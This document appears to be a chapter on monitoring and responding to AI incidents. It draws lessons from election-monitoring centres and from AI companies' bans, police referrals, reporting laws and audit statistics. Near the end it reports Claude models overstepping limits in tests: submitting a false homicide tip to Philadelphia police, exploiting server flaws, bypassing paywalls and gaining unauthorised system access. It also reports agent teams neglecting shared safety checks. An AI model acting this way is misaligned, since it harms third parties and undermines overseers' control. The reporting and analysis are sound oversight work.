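| Company | Share of tickets answered | Tickets answered | Tickets that tagged it |
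|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 84% | 185 | 220 |
| Facebook | 76% | 120 | 158 |
| Google | 89% | 41 | 46 |
| TikTok | 90% | 36 | 40 |

Together the companies answered 382 of 464 requests, or 82 per cent. But the Election Integrity Partnership counted a response whenever a company confirmed that it was investigating, so a company that took no action on a post counts the same as one that removed it within minutes. The rates could also be too low, since a company might have investigated without replying in the ticket system.

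On 7 December 2020, the Partnership ran a program that visited all 4,832 links in its tickets on five platforms to check what had happened to the posts. It found visible action on 35 per cent of them. Platforms had labelled 21 per cent and hidden 1 per cent behind a warning, and 13 per cent were no longer available. TikTok had the highest rate, with 64 per cent of its links no longer available. Premature claims of victory drew action about 45 per cent of the time, more than any other category.

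The other 65 per cent were not necessarily failures. A company might have decided that a post was within its rules, or it might have shown the post to fewer people, which the program could not detect.

The Partnership can't take credit for the whole 35 per cent either. A missing post looks the same whether the platform removed it or the author deleted it. Even when a platform did act, it might have found the post on its own or heard about it from someone else. If the platforms would have acted on, say, 30 per cent of these links anyway, the Partnership's reports would account for the remaining 5 points, or about 240 links. Nobody knows the real figure, because the Partnership had no comparable group of links that it found but didn't report. And since the program checked the links a month after the election, it couldn't tell whether a label had appeared before or after most people saw the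 post.

An AI team can avoid some of this confusion by giving each ticket separate fields for when it told a responder, when the responder replied, what the responder did and whether the harm stopped. For example, if an AI provider tells a customer that thieves are using the customer's access key, the customer may promise to look into it, but the thieves can keep using the key. The provider should check the key's traffic before it closes the ticket.

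### A ladder of responses for AI incidents

The company that runs an AI system can act on many incidents itself, so it needs to decide how far to go. A 2024 Tech Policy Press article describes a set of measures from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They range from blocking particular users and limiting how often people can use a model to withdrawing the model. The ladder below builds on that list and adds notice to outsiders. Its entries on decisions, reversibility and evidence are mostly inferences from the cases in this section.

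| Step | Who decides | Can the company undo it? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block or rate limit | Software, under rules that staff have set | Yes, almost at once | A monitor's score above a fixed level |
| Human review | A trained reviewer | The case can be closed, but someone has read private messages | A flag, a complaint or a pattern across conversations |
| Warning, pause or ban of an account | A reviewer, with a senior colleague for permanent bans | A pause easily, a ban on appeal, though lost work may not come back | Logs, read in context, that point to a breach of the rules |
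| Feature shutdown or model rollback | The product or engineering manager on call, with a safety lead | Usually within hours, but it affects every user | A fault that staff have reproduced, or serious harm that narrower steps can't stop |
| Notice to other developers, authorities or the public | A named senior manager, with legal and safety staff | No, since nobody can recall the information | Confirmed facts kept apart from guesses, or a credible threat to life |

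In line with the rule for acting on uncertain reports, a step generally requires more evidence when a mistake would be more serious. A team doesn't have to take the steps in order. A reviewer who reads a credible threat to kill someone should be able to go straight to the people who contact the police.

**Blocks and limits.** An automatic block suits cases where minutes matter and a mistaken block would do the user little harm. A rate limit is less restrictive and can slow a large phishing campaign while staff work out who is behind it. OpenAI announced a measure of this kind on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

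OpenAI has published a graded response to people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the user first sees a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Further violations can lead to longer restrictions, then to closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

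The company released an image classifier for the same problem, and one early user, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Banning every flagged account automatically would have led to roughly four times as many bans. This is a good reason to put a human reviewer between a classifier and a ban, even when the suspected offence is very serious.

Banning users doesn't fix a fault in a feature or model. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the company can first block answers about that medicine, then switch off all medical answers, and finally roll everyone back to the previous version of the model. Each step stops more wrong answers but also removes more right ones. A rollback also brings back the old version's faults, and it may break products that other businesses have built on the new one.

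Microsoft divides the response to an AI incident into three stages. In the first hour, staff block inputs known to cause the problem, switch on filters or restrict access. Over the first day, they extend the block to similar inputs. Over the following days or weeks, they make a lasting repair to the classifier or the model. Microsoft wants companies to have at least one containment step they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. It also recommends monitoring the model after each stage, because a model that answers correctly once may still fail the next time.

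In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia and then published its findings. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty" index that rated Russia favourably. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website with copied academic work as the centre of the operation. The ban could not take that website down, but publishing the findings lets journalists, platforms and the academics whose work it copied respond.

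Publicity has a drawback when few people have seen the original. The Russian campaign apparently reached small audiences, and a report on it may reach larger ones. The Partnership had the same concern about false claims, so it tried to tell journalists how far each had spread to keep them from amplifying one that hardly anyone had noticed.

A developer that bans a user can warn other developers, which can stop the user from moving to a competitor. Technology companies already share signals about child sexual abuse through a programme called Lantern, which OpenAI has begun to join. But one company's mistake could get an innocent person banned from every other service, so a company that receives a signal should check its own evidence before deciding whether to ban the user.

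Nearly every step on the escalation ladder is unavailable for models that anyone can download, because other people run the copies. The developer can still warn the public and publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

### Referring a user to the police

Referring someone to the police is the hardest step to reverse, but deciding not to can be just as irreversible. The best-documented case began in June 2025, when OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, she killed eight people there, injured about 25 and then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

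Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the earlier decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who assessed whether the user had broken the rules and whether the case warranted a referral. OpenAI found a breach and closed the account, but it did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required.

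The company said it kept that threshold high to protect the privacy of the many people who discuss violence without intending any, and to avoid the harm that a needless referral can do. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a company statement that a young person could be distressed if officers turned up unannounced.

The law firm Edelson says that roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and that some of them wanted to contact Canadian police. Edelson is not a neutral source, because it has publicly pressed OpenAI to disclose what it knew. The government of British Columbia makes a stronger allegation in a lawsuit it filed in California in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province claims the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership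 refused. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI has asked for the dismissal of dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them.

The province also claims that one phone call could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but nobody outside the investigation can judge it. OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations, and the public doesn't know what the user wrote or how ChatGPT replied. Without the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the staff misapplied a reasonable threshold or correctly applied one that was too high. It is also unclear what the police could have done with the information eight months before the shooting.

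Two other parts of the story depend less on the missing conversations.

First, the ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return. A ban protects the company's product, while a referral is meant to protect the people the user might hurt. A company that bans someone for threatening violence also loses its main source of information about that person, so it should decide whether to make a referral when it imposes the ban, rather than assume the ban has dealt with the danger.

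The second is that OpenAI had done little to arrange in advance how it would reach a responder. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) as saying that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. According to the province, OpenAI's staff attended a scheduled meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack without mentioning the shooter's account, and asked for an RCMP contact the following day. By contrast, the centre in Ghana had a representative at police headquarters before the polls opened.

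#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. She also described looser criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will treat a threat as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

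The company had started work on the criteria with outside experts before the shooting, several months before the letter. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone reviewed earlier bans. A company that lowers its threshold should reread the closed cases that fell just short of the old one, since some of those users may still be dangerous.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current procedure. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including what came before and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where investigators rate the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban.

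The police are not always the right responder. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the policy OpenAI described in 2025 did not automatically refer cases of possible self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT directs such users to crisis services. If a teenager has linked an account to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation.

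#### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the looser criteria changed anything. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not said whether the report will include this information.

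One of the two cases that OpenAI offered as evidence of success is disputed. Police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

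If the lawyer is right, investigators had the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. The replies could show that the user was writing fiction, that the chatbot had encouraged him or that he went on after it refused. A referral should include the complete exchange. It should also say how the company identified the user, which facts it has confirmed and whom the police can call with questions. These details matter more when the information passes through several agencies, because the last officer to receive it can't easily ask the reviewer what a message meant.

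Anthropic has made referrals too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts two cases from press reports. In August 2026 a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and informed the San Francisco police. He told a reporter he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. About six weeks later a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her after an automated system flagged the messages and a person reviewed them. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

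Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, complains that Anthropic has not published its threshold for referring cases, who applies it or how quickly they must decide. He makes the same complaint about the cases it chose not to refer, which outsiders normally hear about only after something terrible has happened. He doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after a referral. If it always brings armed officers to someone's door, a high threshold makes sense. But the police may already know something the company doesn't, such as an earlier threat or a recent gun purchase, that could make a seemingly weak message much more significant. Companies and police forces could agree on a lower category of referral, in which an officer checks the information against existing records before anyone visits. That would catch some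 cases that now fall below the threshold. It would also give the police many innocent people's private conversations, so the two sides would have to agree on how soon the police delete information that reveals no threat.

### What the law requires

Referrals like these are mostly voluntary. Laws in the European Union, California and New York do require AI companies to report some incidents, but to regulators and for a different purpose. This was the position at the beginning of December 2026:

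| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to national authorities | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone |
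| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The May agreement delays the EU's rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that follows the code sends a first report within 2 days if its model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

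The European and American laws define incidents very differently. Under the EU's Act, an incident is serious if the AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law covers much rarer events. These include loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if either leads to injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

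None of these duties applied when OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, and they probably would not require a referral to police in a similar case today. Describing violence to a chatbot does not by itself count as an incident under the EU's definition, and an attack by one person with a gun would normally harm fewer people than California's threshold of 50. The laws mainly help regulators learn from harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused, so a company that relied on them to decide when to call the police would almost never do so.

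The deadlines also affect how a monitoring team keeps its records. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, while New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that one has occurred. Article 73 requires the provider to report once it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the set number of days after it learns of the incident. A ticket should therefore record when the first report arrived, when a checker first thought it likely to be true and when the team confirmed it. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and add the rest later, so a team still investigating on the tenth day after a death can't delay its report until it finishes.

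## Staffing for surges and avoiding delay

A legal deadline or a direct line to the police only helps if somebody opens the report in time. The Election Integrity Partnership logged 269 tickets in the two months to 1 November 2020, or between four and five a day. In the next three days it logged 240, or 80 a day, about 18 times the earlier rate. Some of the increase may have come from extra analysts on duty finding more false claims, but the tickets still needed checking.

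### How the Partnership covered the surge

The Election Integrity Partnership divided up to 120 analysts into four-hour shifts that covered as much as 20 hours a day. Eighty tickets in a 20-hour day works out to one every 15 minutes. Each shift had about three junior analysts for each senior one, with a manager on call to make decisions. This ratio suits work in which every ticket needs a first look but fewer need an expert. Short shifts limit fatigue, but analysts may lose track of a case at each change of shift.

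Working groups covered particular regions and communities, so a claim about one state could go to people who already knew that state's voting rules and recent rumours.

Staffing for the average number of tickets would have left a large backlog. The Partnership logged 509 tickets in those 63 days, or about eight a day. A team that could close eight a day would still have had 216 open at the end of 4 November. Even if no more had arrived, it would not have reached the last one until 1 December.

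### Why a nearly full team is slow

Delays also build up without an election. Suppose a monitoring team can handle 100 cases a day and receives fewer than that. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

time in days = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

The model assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, and that they wait in one queue for a team that handles one case at a time, day and night. Handling times average 14.4 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so most cases are short and a few are very long. The last column of the table shows roughly how long the team needs to clear the backlog after a six-hour stoppage, such as a failure of the ticket system.

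| Arrivals per day | Average time per case | Average number of open cases | Time to clear a six-hour stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes | 1 | 6 hours |
| 80 | 72 minutes | 4 | 1 day |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 | Nearly 5 days |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 | About 25 days |

All four teams have enough capacity for their average workload. But when arrivals rise from 80 to 95 a day, an increase of less than a fifth, the average time each case takes quadruples. A team can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, so it needs spare capacity when the cases arrive. Raising capacity from 100 to 105 cases a day would halve the average time at 95 arrivals, from 4.8 hours to 2.4.

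Real delays would probably be longer than these, because reports come in clumps. One faulty answer from a chatbot can bring 50 complaints within an hour. If arrivals stay above capacity, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows until the surge ends or more people start work.

A team can protect urgent cases from delay without hiring anyone. Suppose 10 of the 95 daily cases are urgent and the team always takes those next. The urgent cases then take about 30 minutes on average, and the others take 5.3 hours instead of 4.8. This is a very good trade, but it depends on somebody recognising urgent cases on arrival, because any that are mislabelled will wait with the rest.

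Dividing reviewers into working groups increases delay in this model. If two reviewers can each handle 50 cases a day and share a list that receives 80 a day, a case takes about 80 minutes on average, including the wait. If each has a separate list that receives 40 a day, the average rises to 144 minutes, because one reviewer may be idle while cases wait for the other. Specialists may work faster or make fewer mistakes, which could justify the delay, but they should be able to take cases from one another when one list gets long.

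### When reviewers stop noticing

Extra staff help less if they have stopped paying attention to alerts. People who see many false or unimportant alerts tend to stop responding properly to any of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where software frequently reminds clinicians about tests and treatments. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Clinicians may have been right to ignore some of the reminders, so this doesn't measure how many mistakes they made.

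In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did.

We shouldn't expect the same percentages from people who read chatbot logs, but these illustrate what could happen. In the earlier example of 10 million AI conversations, fewer than 1 per cent of the single monitor's flags were real. A reviewer who missed 30 per cent of its 90 real cases would find 63. Adding a second, independent monitor left 72 real cases and hardly any false alarms, and a reviewer who missed only 7 per cent of those cases would find 67. A company that counted only what its software misses would choose the single monitor, because the second one loses 18 real cases before anybody reads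 them, even though the reviewer would find four more cases with both monitors.

### Work that belongs to nobody

In Ghana in 2016, the veracity team was responsible for asking senders for more information. On WhatsApp, however, the team lead sent most of the replies while also running the whole centre. According to Moreno and colleagues, the lead usually replied only when one of the researchers prompted them to.

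The team lead restricted access to the laptop because the centre's WhatsApp account could be open in only one browser window at a time, and Aggie could stop collecting new messages from a conversation if somebody left it open. This protected message collection but left a busy person to handle most of the replies. The centre could have assigned one trained volunteer per shift to the laptop, with a deputy for breaks.

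Software agents can neglect shared work too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programming agents. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no solution could do both.

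With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, an idea from studies of human bystanders, who may fail to help when others are present. The agents in teams mostly kept to their own modules. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix it once they knew. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. The behaviours were not assigned at random, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

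The attempted remedies are useful for anyone who organises a team:

- Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.
- Neither did requiring agents to refer safety concerns to the manager, or having them review each other's work.
- Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked on three models but unevenly on the other two.
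- A safety lead combined with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable.

In a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to limit misinformation, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. All the models came from Anthropic, and a team of people may respond differently. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the common instruction that everyone should watch for problems. A monitoring team could instead name one person per shift who is responsible for unassigned cases and can pause a feature without asking permission. The study applies more directly to a company that uses teams of AI agents to review its logs, since those agents may also leave problems to one another.

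### Surges without an election day

AI monitoring has no polling day, but it does have busy periods, and they give different amounts of warning.

**Model releases.** A company knows a model's release date in advance and can schedule extra reviewers. It can also control the size of the surge, which no election centre can do. In the earlier example, a faulty chatbot gave 40 wrong answers a day about medicine doses. If the company had first released that version to a random 5 per cent of users, the chatbot would have given about two a day while reviewers looked for faults. The company can then delay the wider release until the reviewers have caught up.

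Misuse can go viral when somebody posts a method for getting round a model's safeguards and thousands of people try it that evening. The company can't schedule staff for this in advance, so it needs people on call, including staff from other departments who have already practised on old cases. Much of the traffic will look alike, so one senior reviewer can identify the pattern and have software block or group the rest.

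An outage brings many complaints about one incident, which can hide an unrelated report of someone in danger. It may also stop the monitoring. For example, Aggie could lose WhatsApp messages whenever the centre's laptop lost power or its internet connection. An AI company whose monitors fail should keep the logs from that period and plan for the extra work of checking them afterwards.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

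On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides. Claude filled in and submitted the tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case."

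The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic learned of the tip on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), which says the company called the police on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident and, if the earlier date is right, another nine to report it.

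The police called the delay "unacceptable". They said their own safeguards had limited the harm, and objected to an AI system passing off invented information as a tip from someone who knew about a killing. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers the submission of sensitive forms and three other kinds of behaviour. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning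 Claude works around obstacles when it should stop, and says it is changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

"Persistence" does not obviously explain the tip. Claude had instructions to carry out tasks on web pages, and the press accounts mention no obstacle it had to get past. The low impact was also partly luck, because the website's spam filter stopped the tip more than two months before Anthropic knew about it.

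Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew there was something to report, so calling the police sooner would have saved at most nine days. The public accounts don't explain the other 72 days. Perhaps an alert waited in a queue, nobody was responsible for checking these tests, or no monitor was set up to detect submitted forms. More reviewers would help only in the first case.

Anthropic had found another incident late that summer. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the set containing this case. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

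The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. At one minute each, those would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work. Spare staff could not cover that. People can handle only the small remainder left after Claude's review, and the queueing arithmetic applies to that remainder.

For the most urgent cases, software can act before a person is free. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier might not have caught the false tip, because that test apparently used real web pages on purpose. A simpler rule that blocked form submissions except on sites staff had approved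 would have stopped the tip on 18 July.

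## Finding out what was missed and whether the response worked

A monitoring team learns about its false alarms because somebody has to deal with each one, but it usually doesn't find out about the incidents it missed. The centre in Ghana is a rare case in which researchers later counted the missed incidents, at least for WhatsApp.

### What the monitors in Ghana missed

After the 2016 election, Moreno and colleagues had two team members read each of the 2,799 WhatsApp messages and sort them into ten categories. They found 39 messages that reported something a responder could act on and 16 that added important details to such a report. The monitors had attached 11 of these 55 messages to incidents, along with six messages from other categories.

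- Recall: 11 / 55 = 20 per cent
- Precision: 11 / 17 = 65 per cent

The precision figure is probably too low. Three of the six messages not counted as useful came from the centre's own staff, and the researchers put every staff message in a separate category, regardless of its content. If all three were useful, precision was 14 / 17, or 82 per cent.

Recall is harder to interpret. The 44 missed messages can't be counted as 44 missed incidents, because several may have described the same event and the monitors may have known about some events from other media. Aggie's batches of 15 could also split a conversation between readers. One volunteer avoided WhatsApp reports altogether because, unlike tweets, they came without a link for contacting the sender. A short instruction before the vote could have prevented this.

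The centre may have missed more than this, because the researchers, like the monitors, could not judge the 292 photos, voice messages and other non-text items. Recall may also have been different for tweets, which made up most of the stream.

### Three ways to estimate misses

A few people can sort 2,799 messages by hand, but not ten million chatbot conversations. A team monitoring at that scale has to estimate how much it missed.

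In a **random audit**, reviewers read a random sample of the items that no monitor flagged. If 2 of 1,000 are real cases, then about 0.2 per cent of all unflagged items probably are too.

Random sampling works badly when misses are rare. If there are ten real cases among ten million conversations, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Finding none doesn't rule out a large number of misses either. When a random sample of *n* items contains no real cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3 / *n* (with 95 per cent confidence). For a sample of 1,000, that is 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 of the ten million conversations.

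Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a real example of such rare cases. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A random sample of 1 per cent of the runs would have had a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 per cent sample would have had a 47 per cent chance.

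A team can find more missed cases by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations that scored just below a monitor's threshold and find three real cases. They can estimate that the 10,000 contain about 30. They should still read some conversations with very low scores, because a monitor may give a low score to a new kind of misuse.

**Planted cases.** The team adds cases whose correct outcome it already knows and tracks them through the process. Suppose it plants 50 cases of misuse. The monitor flags 45, reviewers recognise 36 of those, and 34 reach the right responder. Recall for the whole process is 68 per cent, and the most cases are lost at review. With only 50 cases, the true figure could be from about 54 to 79 per cent.

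Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of. If the testers copy last year's attacks, the result is weak evidence of how many of this year's attacks would be caught. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to tell planted cases from real ones, or they may check the planted ones more carefully than usual.

**Two independent sources.** Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, known as capture-recapture, can estimate the total number of incidents:

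*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of incidents each source found, and *m* is the number both found. Suppose an automated monitor finds 60 incidents, users report 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The estimate is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The monitor found 30 of the users' 50 incidents, or 60 per cent, so its own 60 incidents are probably about 60 per cent of the total. The two lists contain 80 different incidents, which leaves about 20 that neither source found.

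The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. But monitors and users both tend to notice blatant cases, which makes the estimate too low. If another 100 incidents were too subtle for either to notice, the true total would be 200, but the formula would still give 100. The estimate is too high when the sources look for different things. If the monitor mainly detects misuse, users mainly complain about wrong answers, and only five incidents appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 600. Failing to match two records of the same incident also inflates the estimate.

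OpenAI has made this kind of comparison for the system that monitors its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. In the formula, *m* therefore equals *n*₂, which gives an estimate of zero missed interactions. That estimate may be too low, because employees probably report the most obvious misbehaviour. It is also weak evidence if there were few reports. If employees had reported only five interactions, a monitor with 60 per cent recall would still have had an 8 per cent chance of catching them all.

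None of these methods works on traffic that is left out of the comparison. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations from its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors helped train and test models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off the logging of flagged exchanges, so an audit that sampled from the monitoring system's records could not have included any of them. Before estimating recall, a company should compare how many exchanges its models handled with how many its monitors checked.

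### How far reviewers agree

All these estimates depend on people deciding which cases are real. If two reviewers would count different WhatsApp messages as actionable, the 20 per cent recall figure would depend on who reviewed them. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion but did not publish how often they disagreed.

The Election Integrity Partnership did publish how often its coders agreed. They answered ten questions about each ticket, with 71 possible choices between them, and two coders agreed on average 89 per cent of the time. They would often have agreed by chance, though, because most labels apply to few tickets. For example, two people who each apply a label to a random 5 per cent of tickets will agree on about 90 per cent of the tickets, nearly always because neither applied it.

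Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Partnership's kappa was 0.629, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Together with the observed agreement of 89 per cent, this implies that the coders would have agreed roughly 72 per cent of the time by chance. They therefore achieved about 18 of the 28 percentage points available above chance.

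The Partnership considered this substantial agreement. But an average can be high even when one label is badly defined, as "fraud" was here, so a team should calculate kappa for each label separately. A high kappa still doesn't prove that the labels are right.

Reviewers can also be wrong when they overrule a monitor. In 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged as faulty some of the simulated tasks used to train its models. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in use for longer. An audit of only unflagged items would have missed these errors, so audits also need a separate sample of dismissed flags.

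### Did any of it reduce harm?

Finding an incident is useful only if somebody then responds in a way that helps. The centre in Ghana seldom learned whether anybody had done so. Of the ten WhatsApp incidents it marked as escalated, it had published five on its website, which few people read. Moreno and colleagues also thought most of the incidents were not severe, which limits how much harm even a perfect response could have prevented.

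The most convincing successes are individual cases whose outcome is known. The woman whose proxy could not vote got help from the Electoral Commission, and reinforcements went to the polling station in Greater Accra where voting had stopped. In both cases, the report fairly clearly led to the response. But organisers remember and retell their successes, and even without the reports, the police or the Commission might have heard about these problems from someone else an hour later.

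The Election Integrity Partnership has much better records, but they mostly describe its output. Platforms answered its tickets much faster as election day approached, and they acted on about a third of the links it had collected. The claims it was tracking still merged into a larger story about a stolen election, and on 6 January 2021 an armed mob stormed the US Capitol. Neither these events nor the response figures show whether the Partnership's work helped, because we don't know what would have happened without it.

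Some responses may even have done harm. The Partnership found that suspending accounts and removing or labelling posts sometimes fed the belief that platforms were covering up the truth, so a ticket that ended with a removed post was not necessarily a success.

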